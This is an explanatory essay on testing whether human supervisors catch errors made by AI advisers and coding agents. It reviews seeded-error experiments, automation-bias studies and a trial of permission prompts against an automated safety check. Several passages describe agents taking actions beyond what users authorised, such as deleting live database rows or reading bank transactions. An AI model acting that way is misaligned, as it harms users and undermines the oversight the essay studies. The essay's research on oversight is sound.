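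Errors that almost everyone catches or almost everyone misses also reveal little about whether an intervention works, but deliberately varying difficulty is still useful. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of graded severity in scientific papers, and most AI reviewers detected more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. A similar test of human supervisors could show whether training helps them catch subtle errors or only those they were already likely to notice.

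Well-matched items can still be a poor sample of real work. Experts told Paskov and colleagues that studies have to limit participants' options to stay manageable, and that a result for one route to a goal may not hold for another. One expert recommended asking specialists and decision-makers, before the study, how well its tasks represent the real ones. In the chair example, an experienced buyer might say that agents rarely omit delivery charges but often miss a minimum order.

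### What participants know and what they have at stake

Participants may check more carefully if they know they are being tested on spotting errors. In *Phishing for the Truth*, Parsons, McCormac and colleagues (2013) asked 117 people to manage 50 emails and told only half of them that the study was about phishing. The informed group took longer and handled the phishing emails significantly better. They were better at telling fraudulent emails from real ones (higher sensitivity, in signal detection theory), not just readier to call emails fraudulent. Subtracting false challenges from the challenge rate would therefore not correct for the effect of knowing about the test.

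People can also become suspicious without a warning, as happened to the programmer who wondered after a failure whether there was "a trap in the questions". Researchers can ask about suspicion at the end, but some people may have become suspicious because they caught an error. Excluding everyone who was suspicious would then remove many of the people who had challenged errors, making supervisors look more complacent than they were. A better approach is to assign warnings at random, as Parsons and colleagues did, and report both groups' results. A general reminder that agents make mistakes is closer to ordinary working conditions than an announcement that this agent's work contains planted errors.

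Low stakes may reduce challenge rates, as they apparently did for one participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. Tang and colleagues gave people fictional personal details, so nobody risked their own privacy. One participant said they wouldn't let an agent shop for them in real life "because it's my money". But several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study thought they would put less effort into checking in everyday life. A laboratory rate could therefore be too high or too low. Paying for correct judgments, as Wen and colleagues did, raises the stakes, but it also reminds people that someone is marking their answers.

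### Consent and debriefing

Withholding the purpose of a study avoids some of this suspicion, but people then agree to take part without knowing everything that will happen. Tang and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics board and did not tell participants that the study was about manipulative designs. Hakim and colleagues (2020) describe sending people fraudulent emails at home or work as perhaps the "gold standard" for measuring susceptibility to phishing. In some studies that did this, people agreed to install a browser plug-in that supposedly tracked their daily internet use, without knowing that the study was about phishing.

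Researchers can often get consent for an experiment with an agent without an elaborate cover story. They can say that participants will review an agent's work, that some of it may be wrong, and that the researchers will explain the full purpose afterwards. They should also disclose any risk that might affect someone's decision to take part. They should keep the agent away from real accounts and data, because if the chair order went through, for instance, the false report would cost somebody money.

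The debriefing should identify the seeded errors, correct any false information and explain why the researchers concealed them. Participants should then be able to withdraw their data, since they didn't know the full purpose when they agreed to provide it. Everyone needs to be debriefed, not just those who ask. *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Distler, 2023), a field experiment with targeted phishing emails, found that the people who fell for the attack did not tell anyone. Someone who has approved a seeded error may be just as reluctant to mention it, and may need to hear that the researchers designed it to look right. Tests on employees require further safeguards, because a missed error could affect their jobs.

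## Comparison groups that separate automation bias from the effect of bad information

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025 and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half had access to the model's unaltered recommendations, and the other half had access to recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

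Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The group with sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for the group with flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

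These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the errors had no effect on those cases, the unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in first-choice diagnoses came entirely from the other three, where it would have been about 29 points. Even that gap would not measure how often physicians challenged the errors, because a physician who rejected the false recommendation but settled on a different wrong diagnosis would still lose marks.

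Qazi and colleagues concluded that the errors did harm by inducing automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source, so the trial doesn't isolate a bias towards machines. A mistaken remark from a senior colleague can also send a physician looking for the wrong disease. To show that the errors did more harm because they came from a machine, the trial would have needed a group of physicians who received the same errors from another source, which it didn't have. It also had no group working without ChatGPT's advice, since both groups had access to it according to Akhtar and colleagues' registration of the trial, *Trust or Verify?* (2025).

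The trial can still help a hospital estimate how much damage an AI's errors could do, because those errors harm patients whatever the reason physicians accept them. But the remedy depends on the reason. Warnings about AI might help if physicians trust machines too much. If any plausible claim can mislead them, they need better ways to check claims, and a warning about AI could send them to an equally unreliable colleague.

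The same objection applies to an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls it the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These differences are large, but they come from comparing good advice with bad advice, all of it attributed to AI, so they don't separate automation bias from the effect of bad information.

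### What each comparison can show

In the earlier test, an agent reports that Birch is the cheapest supplier of office chairs, although Alder is cheaper once delivery is included. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to four groups, let all of them open the suppliers' quotes, and count how many choose Birch. The results here are invented.

| What people receive besides the quotes | Share who choose Birch |
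|---|---|
| A correct report from the agent | 4% |
| No report | 12% |
| The false report, attributed to a colleague | 40% |
| The same false report, attributed to the agent | 46% |

Replacing the agent's correct report with its false one raises the error rate by 42 points, the kind of difference Qazi and colleagues measured. Eight of those points come from losing the help of a correct report. Another 28 come from receiving a false claim, and would have occurred even if a colleague had made it. Only the remaining six depend on the claim coming from a machine.

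Including a group with no report lets researchers test a more practical question, whether people do worse with a faulty agent than alone. Skitka could test this because some of her students flew without an aid. Borrowing such a group from another study is risky. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested physicians with and without access to a language model. Those without it had a median score of 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The physicians in Pakistan who saw flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% on a similar scale. But these were different physicians with different training, so the match may well be a coincidence and doesn't establish that the physicians in Pakistan did as well as they would have alone.

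A fifth group would help, in which people receive the correct report and believe that a colleague wrote it. The agent's name may make people more willing to accept both true and false reports. In signal detection theory, that would be a change in their criterion, and it might even improve their decisions if the agent is usually right. It would be more worrying if the agent's name made them accept more false reports without accepting more true ones.

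Even the six points may not reflect bias, because someone who knows nothing about either source could reasonably expect software to add up delivery charges more reliably than a colleague. To rule this out, researchers can tell both groups that their source has the same record of accuracy.

Comparing these groups doesn't show whether the false report misled a particular person who chose Birch. Researchers would also need that person's own first answer, as with Clara's contracts.

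### The same mistake from an AI or a colleague

An experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece made the comparison that the physician trial lacked. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each teacher one piece of student work in their own subject, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a checklist of which of the student's five answers were correct. The suggestion was too harsh for some teachers, whose student had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for others, whose student had only one and deserved a 2. The researchers also randomly told teachers that the suggestion came from a colleague or from an AI system. They then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the one the work deserved.

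When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' marks were off by an average of 1.38 points if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.58 if they thought an AI had. The paper's headline figure, a 22% larger error with the AI label, comes from an adjusted estimate of 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50). The unadjusted difference between the two averages is 0.20 points, or 14%.

When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Marks were off by 1.93 points with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label. The adjusted difference is less precise here, because its interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41 and so includes an effect as large as the one for harsh suggestions. However, Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient suggestions when they analysed both together.

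Megalokonomou suggested in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people defer to an AI only when it is strict, because they "read that as competence". In the paper's statistical analysis, teachers' views of the AI's ability and responsibility account for much of the effect. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying what they had just done.

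The effect of the label did not differ significantly with teaching experience. The label had a significant effect among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who considered themselves good with technology, but not among their counterparts. Monash Business School describes the young, highly educated and technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The analysis doesn't establish this, because it compares how much the label mattered within each group. A group could respond strongly to the label and still correct more of the AI's error than another group. Goulas and colleagues also advise caution because some of the intervals overlap.

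The experiment meets the central objection of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, because the false information was identical and only its supposed source changed. The suggested mark was wrong by three points. Teachers' marks were still off by 46% of that error when the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's, and by 53% when it was labelled as an AI's. Most of the remaining error therefore occurred under either label, which supports their broader point. It is unclear how much of that error came from the suggestion, since no teachers marked the work without one.

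The teachers also were not told how accurate either grader usually was, so some may have thought they had good reason to trust the AI more. Because the suggested mark was never right in any condition, the experiment can't rule out that the AI label made teachers defer more to harsh marks in general, including deserved ones.

Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was also unusually easy. A teacher could work out the right mark by counting the correct answers on the checklist. People who review an agent's code have no such list. When they are unsure, they may rely on the agent more or examine its work more closely.

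#### When the label makes no difference

Labelling advice as the work of an AI did not significantly affect the diagnoses of either radiologists or other physicians reading chest X-rays in *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021). In the study, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine each reviewed eight cases, with accurate advice on six and inaccurate advice on two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the participants saw it labelled as coming from an AI. Radiologists performed 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians 38% better.

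Many of these physicians deferred to bad advice regardless of its source. Of the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis on both cases with inaccurate advice, and 28% got both right. Of the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right.

The study could have missed a modest effect of the label. Participants gave 530 answers after inaccurate advice, about 265 under each label, but distinguishing 50% accuracy from 60% takes about 385 answers per group. Still, the study makes it unlikely that a special trust in machines accounts for most of the harm from bad advice.

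*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up with the same materials, used only correct advice. Physicians' diagnoses were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI. The paper suggests that people forgive an AI's errors less readily than a person's, which could explain why radiologists in the first study, who saw errors, rated AI advice lower. If so, the number of planted errors affects both how participants treat the source and how often they can object.

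Outside medicine, labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive in an experiment with 1,601 people (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*).

Experiments that change only the source's label also leave out much of what distinguishes an AI from a colleague in practice. An agent can produce a fluent explanation for any conclusion within seconds, and a supervisor may have seen it succeed hundreds of times. These experiments hold such factors constant to isolate the label's effect, so they could find no difference even if people defer more to real agents than to real colleagues.

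### Seeing the AI's answer first

In the X-ray experiment, physicians saw the advice before making their own diagnosis. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians typically ask a colleague only after reviewing a case themselves. Advice that arrives earlier could act as an anchor, leading physicians to look for features that confirm it.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, directly tested whether it matters if people see an AI's suggestion before or after making a first judgment. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose a range of skin diseases. Each person judged 12 images twice. In half of the conditions, people decided alone and then again with the AI's suggestion. In the others, they saw the suggestion from the start, then reconsidered after it had disappeared.

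The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were wrong on every image that the AI got wrong. Among the public, showing the AI's suggestion first raised the share of deferential participants by an average of 8.4 percentage points. The largest increase among physicians was 19 percentage points, for those who also saw an explanation written by a language model. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, Xu said the effect was "visible not only among laypeople but even among physicians".

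However, none of the increases was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants. The adjusted difference was 12 points (interval −4 to 29) for physicians who saw explanations, and close to zero for those who saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either population.

The paper's definition of deference can also include physicians who ignored the AI. Before seeing the AI's suggestion, physicians named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases. A physician with that accuracy who ignored the AI would have a 78% chance of being wrong on both of two given images (0.885² ≈ 0.78), and would count as deferential if those were the images the AI got wrong. The low starting accuracy also casts doubt on the paper's finding that physicians were "resilient" to the AI's errors.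 Wrong advice hardly reduced their accuracy, which was already too low to fall much.

The results for the public are easier to interpret, because people judged nearly 70% of the images correctly by themselves. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6 points if they saw only its prediction and confidence, and by 21.1 points if they also saw the language model's explanation. When the AI was right, the explanation helped more than the bare prediction. These people had recorded their own judgement first, so the falls can't come simply from difficult images that they would have misjudged anyway. But an equally fluent explanation from a person might have misled them just as much.

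It remains plausible that people defer more when they see an AI's answer before forming their own. That would also fit the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues, in which people who predicted rearrests before seeing an AI's prediction came closer to the ideal amount of reliance. Supervisors usually see an agent's finished work before they have an answer of their own. If this order does increase deference, tests that ask people for their own answer first will overstate how often supervisors challenge errors at work.

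### When people distrust the machine

Some experiments find the opposite of automation bias. In *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), 372 Danish primary care physicians read case descriptions of possible urinary tract infection. They made their decisions, received a new piece of evidence, and decided again. The evidence was equally accurate for everyone, but some physicians saw it as an AI prediction and others as the result of a dipstick test, which they commonly use.

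Physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI than to an equally accurate dipstick test. For example, if a dipstick result raised a physician's estimate of the chance of infection from 40% to 60%, the equivalent AI prediction would raise it to only about 52%. Roughly a third of the physicians largely ignored the AI. A belief that the AI performed worse would not justify the difference, since the two were equally accurate. But the dipstick is a familiar test, so the result could reflect caution about new tools more than a preference for people over machines.

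This scepticism did not make the physicians' decisions safer overall. Those who used the AI wrongly treated its positive and negative predictions as equally informative. Huang and colleagues found that mistakes in processing the information led to more antibiotic prescribing.

Radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight in an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists wrongly treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent. If a radiologist and an AI rely on the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests. So a radiologist could give the AI too little weight in general and still become too confident when it agreed with them.

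In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians who had the model missed much of its possible benefit, but this may be because they asked it poor questions rather than because they rejected good answers.

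Recording a first judgement helps to distinguish such explanations. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* compared doctors' diagnoses before and after they saw an AI's suggestion about Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, the doctors disregarded a correct suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis, while in 8% a correct suggestion led them to correct a wrong diagnosis.

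A questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for a comparison group, because what people say about AI doesn't reliably show which way they will err. The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment rated AI advice as worse but were no better at resisting it. The Greek teachers thought less of the AI than of a colleague and still let more of its harsh marks stand. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant", Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026) in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

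## Rare dangers and long sessions: approving an agent's commands

The physicians who received flawed advice in Qazi and colleagues' trial saw errors in half their cases, and the Greek teachers saw a wrong mark every time. A developer who approves an agent's commands may see hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one. Anthropic studied this situation with 1,053 paid testers and published the results in August 2026, in the post announcing that an automated check would replace most permission prompts.

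A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than in their own code, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one routine permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

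Of the 1,053 testers, 143 blocked the command, a challenge rate of 13.6% (95% interval 11.5% to 15.7%). Testers blocked it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

### The testers compared with the automated check

Anthropic also ran the same commands through its automated check, a second AI model that blocks actions that seem destructive, irreversible or outside what the user authorised. The check blocked 937 of the commands (89%). The tester had approved 800 of those and blocked the other 137. The tester also blocked six commands that the check allowed.

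| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and the check judged the same commands, so the gap between them can't be due to one side having easier ones. They disagreed about 806 commands, and the check was right about 800 of them, which is far too lopsided to be chance.

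These testers would also have added little to the check as a second line of defence. Together, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the check caught, but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. If the two had failed independently, testers would have caught about 16 of those 116 instead of six. So the commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. But Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the study used, and if there were only a few, a single difficult one could have produced this pattern.

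The comparison also needs false-challenge rates, but the post gives none from the trial for either the check or the testers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives some figures for the check. At that time, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Those 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so some people evidently do catch such actions. Anthropic called the check "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

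Without the testers' false-challenge rate, we can't calculate their sensitivity (d′, how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones) or their criterion (c, how much suspicion they needed before objecting). The table shows what both would be at three possible rates.

| Safe prompts that testers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.48 | 1.84 |
| 3% | 0.78 | 1.49 |
| 13.6% | 0 | 1.10 |

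In the first row, testers can distinguish dangerous commands fairly well but hardly ever object. In the last row, they reject prompts at random. The middle row uses the 3% rejection rate of Claude Code's users, who may behave quite differently.

### How far the 13.6% applies to real work

The testers had nothing of their own to lose. In a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82% of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests said they were more likely to grant one in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who approved a command to delete a folder because they thought the folder was disposable made a sensible decision, at least if they were right. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may try harder than usual.

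The testers' behaviour also fits what practitioners say about themselves. In the same survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). About a third had become less careful over time. But 77% said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That habit would catch many dangerous commands if people always recognised such requests, but someone who is skimming may not.

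Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so there are no repeated answers from the same person to adjust for. But this also means we can't tell whether about one tester in seven catches nearly every dangerous command, or every tester catches about one in seven. Choosing supervisors more carefully could help in the first case but not in the second, because all testers would be equally likely to miss a danger.

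The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret than the overall rate because Anthropic doesn't report whether the researchers chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, or how many testers reached 50 prompts. Testers who approve everything instantly will get through more prompts in an hour than those who read them. Suppose half the testers are quick and catch 5% of dangers throughout the session, while the other half are careful and catch 29%. Early in the session, the average is 17%. If only the quick testers reach 50 prompts, the rate there is 5%, even though nobody has become less vigilant. Assigning each tester a position for the dangerous prompt in advance, and making sure everyone reaches it, would rule out this explanation.

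Anthropic was also promoting the check that came out ahead, so it had an interest in the choice of test, though this is no reason to doubt the counts, which the vendor recorded. An automated check probably handles "clearly dangerous" commands best. Commands that are harmless in general but wrong for the project might have favored a knowledgeable person more.

#### An experiment that recorded false challenges

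In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), one group of 34 people without professional software backgrounds approved or denied each of 18 actions that an agent proposed during a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. People blocked an average of 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the required actions, which makes the false-challenge rate 5.9%. These rates give a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.7.

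So people who approve actions one at a time can object fairly often without obstructing the work. But their task differed from the testers' in several ways that could explain the higher rate. Nearly four in ten actions were unrequested, the prompts described each action in plain language, and the job took under two and a half minutes on average.

Yan's unrequested actions also weren't all dangerous. Only 12% of people blocked a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, whereas 79% blocked a public post saying the user was travelling. Some who allowed the call presumably thought it was a good idea.

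### What happened in real sessions

Many users of Claude Code have stopped answering some or all of its permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of those who ran it from the command line had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were broad, such as those allowing any Python script, which can do almost anything. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

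The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that users still see. Their rules should have removed many routine commands, leaving a larger share of unusual ones, yet users approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's March post put the rate at 93%. The rise could mean that users grew less careful, or that the agent improved and asked to do fewer objectionable things.

Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with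 the automated check.

This comparison is observational because users chose their own mode. In March, Anthropic advised that the check should not replace careful review on high-stakes systems. Users who followed that advice would have kept manual approval for the work most likely to cause serious harm, which would make manual approval look worse even if the two modes were equally safe.

The flagging could also distort the result. For example, there could be 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 automatic ones, with serious harm in 63 of each. The safety system might flag all the harmful sessions and enough harmless ones to bring the totals to 1,000 manual and 2,625 automatic. It might flag more automatic sessions because it also picks up dangerous actions that the check has blocked. Serious harm would then appear in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged automatic ones, as Anthropic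 found, even though both kinds of session were equally safe. These counts are invented, but only a comparison of harm rates across all sessions, for similar work, could rule out this kind of distortion.

### Why users reject more plans than commands

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of single requests, but the two kinds of rejection don't mean the same thing. According to Anthropic's user guide *Permission modes*, users turn down a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and telling the agent what to change. Someone who likes the plan but wants one more feature would choose this option, so the 39% includes ordinary revision. The rates may also differ because users read plans but click through prompts.

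A plan also contains many decisions. If a user has a 3% chance of rejecting each prompt, independently of the others, the chance of rejecting at least one of 16 is 39%. A user might therefore be as likely to reject at least one of 16 separate commands as to reject a single plan that covers the same work.

Approval requests also differ in how much information they give supervisors. Most permission prompts show a raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies as the least informative format. Plans and displays of changed lines give the most information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but allows whatever code the script contains. Even a supervisor who studied that prompt carefully would have no grounds for refusing it, so approving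 it doesn't show a lack of attention.

Finally, plans come before the work, when changing direction is easy. By the time a command appears, the user has usually accepted the approach that led to it, and may see the command as just a consequence. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, users may approve a command they dislike because they don't want the agent to abandon an approach they like.

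To isolate attention, researchers could show one group of users a plan that includes deleting the only backup of a database, and show another group the same deletion as a single command. If the users who saw the plan objected more often, and did not also object more to sound plans, that would be much better evidence of a difference in attention than the gap between 39% and 3%.

### Rare targets are easy to miss

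People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Specialists also miss more when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe tested expert readers of mammograms in the clinic, where cancers are rare, and then in a setting where they were common. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the experts missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the second setting, so the difficulty of the images can't explain the difference.

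In a baggage-screening game, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. This matters when people approve an agent's commands because each kind of dangerous command is rarer than dangerous commands overall. A developer might see a risky deletion every few weeks, but see a command that sends a password to an outside server only once in a career.

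Much of the effect seems to come from a stricter criterion, meaning that people need more evidence before they say that a target is there. Rarity usually lowers false alarms as well as hits, as a stricter criterion would (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*). Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, and only one worked, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. They gave people short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they were right. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, which again suggests a change in criterion. As explained earlier, a stricter criterion for rarer dangers can be rational if misses aren't too harmful.

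Rarity could also lower sensitivity. Searchers who rarely find anything tend to give up on each image sooner, so they collect less evidence. Their minds may also wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 participants search displays, 10% or 50% of which contained a target, and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. A supervisor whose mind is wandering can't tell a dangerous command from a safe one, however low their threshold for objecting.

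Anthropic's trial had no group for whom dangerous commands were common, so it can't show how many of the misses were due to rarity. Researchers could easily add such a group, for instance by making one prompt in five dangerous, and compare how often the two groups blocked the same command at the same point in the session.

### Detection over a long watch

The other mechanism is that vigilance declines over time. Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s because radar operators were missing signals towards the end of their watches. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), he had people spend two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, one per second. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later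 half-hour, so most of the decline happened early.

Later researchers used signal detection theory to look for the cause. False alarms often fell along with hits, so people had become more reluctant to respond without becoming worse at seeing the signal. In 1979, Raja Parasuraman, who later led the flight-simulation experiments on complacency, found that sensitivity declined when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with something held in memory. Approving commands also relies on memory, because the supervisor must remember what the agent is supposed to be doing, but prompts usually arrive much more slowly than events did in the 1979 experiments.

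Another important difference is that a double jump is gone in a second, so anyone who looks away misses it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screening images stay in view until the reader moves on, and permission prompts do too. Even a tired supervisor always has the chance to read the command. Over a session, the willingness to read may therefore decline more than the ability to see.

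A change in either measure could explain the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial. The table shows what each explanation would require, starting from the sensitivity of 0.78 or the false-challenge rate of 3% used earlier.

| | Early in the session | After 50 or more prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands blocked in the trial | 17% | 5% |
| Safe prompts rejected, if only the criterion changed | 4.1% | 0.8% |
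| Sensitivity (d′), if safe prompts rejected stayed at 3% | 0.93 | 0.24 |

Counting the safe prompts that testers rejected at each stage would help explain why they rejected fewer dangerous ones late in the session. If they also rejected far fewer safe prompts by then, they had mainly become more reluctant to object. If they rejected as many safe prompts as before, they had become worse at telling safe from dangerous. The remedy depends on the explanation, because easier ways to object might help a reluctant supervisor but would do little for one who has stopped reading.

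Even that count would not separate the effect of tiredness from the effect of rarity. A tester who meets the danger on the fifty-first prompt has more reason to expect a safe command than one who meets it on the sixth, even if both are wide awake. Someone with no idea how common dangers are could reasonably estimate the chance that the next prompt is dangerous at one in seven after five safe prompts and one in 52 after 50 (by Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary danger and one imaginary safe prompt to the record). To tell the two effects apart, researchers could give some testers a long break after 50 prompts. The break should relieve their fatigue but wouldn't change what they had learned about how rare dangers are.

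### Why vigilance costs more as agents improve

If supervisors check less when errors are rare, an employer might pay them to check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that this becomes more expensive as AI becomes more reliable. They call it the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine.

An employer can usually see whether an output was right but not whether anyone checked it. Suppose the employer pays the supervisor a fixed amount for every correct output. A check takes one minute of the supervisor's time, worth 50 cents, and always reveals any error. If the agent gets 10% of its outputs wrong, checking raises the supervisor's chance of being paid by 10 percentage points. The payment must then be at least $5 to make checking worthwhile, because 10% of $5 is 50 cents. If the agent gets only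 1% wrong, the payment must be at least $50.

| Outputs that are wrong | Payment needed per correct output | Cost of paying for 100 outputs | Loss if nobody checks, at $1,000 per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $500 | $10,000 |
| 1% | $50 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $50,000 | $100 |

With the least reliable agent, the employer pays $500 to avoid losing $10,000. With an agent that is wrong 1% of the time, it would have to pay $5,000 to avoid losing $1,000, so it gives up on checking and accepts the loss, which leaves it $500 worse off than with the least reliable agent. Checking all 100 outputs would take only $50 of the supervisor's time, but the employer has no cheap way to make sure the supervisor does it. Bastani and Cachon therefore suggest that a rational organisation may sometimes prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

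Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that if pay depends only on how accurate the outputs are, the amount needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero, however complicated the payment scheme. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the amount needed grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the error rate. That is a hundredfold increase when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%. For other schemes, the minimum they prove grows much more slowly. If the supervisor values each extra dollar equally, it rises with the logarithm of 1/p, so it triples over the same range.

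These results assume that pay can't fall below zero, which rules out fines. In the example, a $50 fine for each missed error would give the same incentive at a 1% error rate. A supervisor who always checked would never pay it, so the employer would need to cover only the 50 cents. But real supervisors sometimes miss errors even when they check, and few would accept a job in which an honest mistake could cost them $500, the fine needed at a 0.1% error rate. The threat of dismissal works like a fine, but it is a weak incentive if errors are so rare that someone who never checks can expect to keep the job for years.

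The argument applies less directly to developers who use an agent on their own projects, because they bear the loss themselves. If a bad command would cost a developer $1,000, a 50-cent check is worth doing when more than one command in 2,000 is bad. Below that rate, the check costs more than it saves, so skipping it is the right decision and doesn't show a problem with the developer's incentives.

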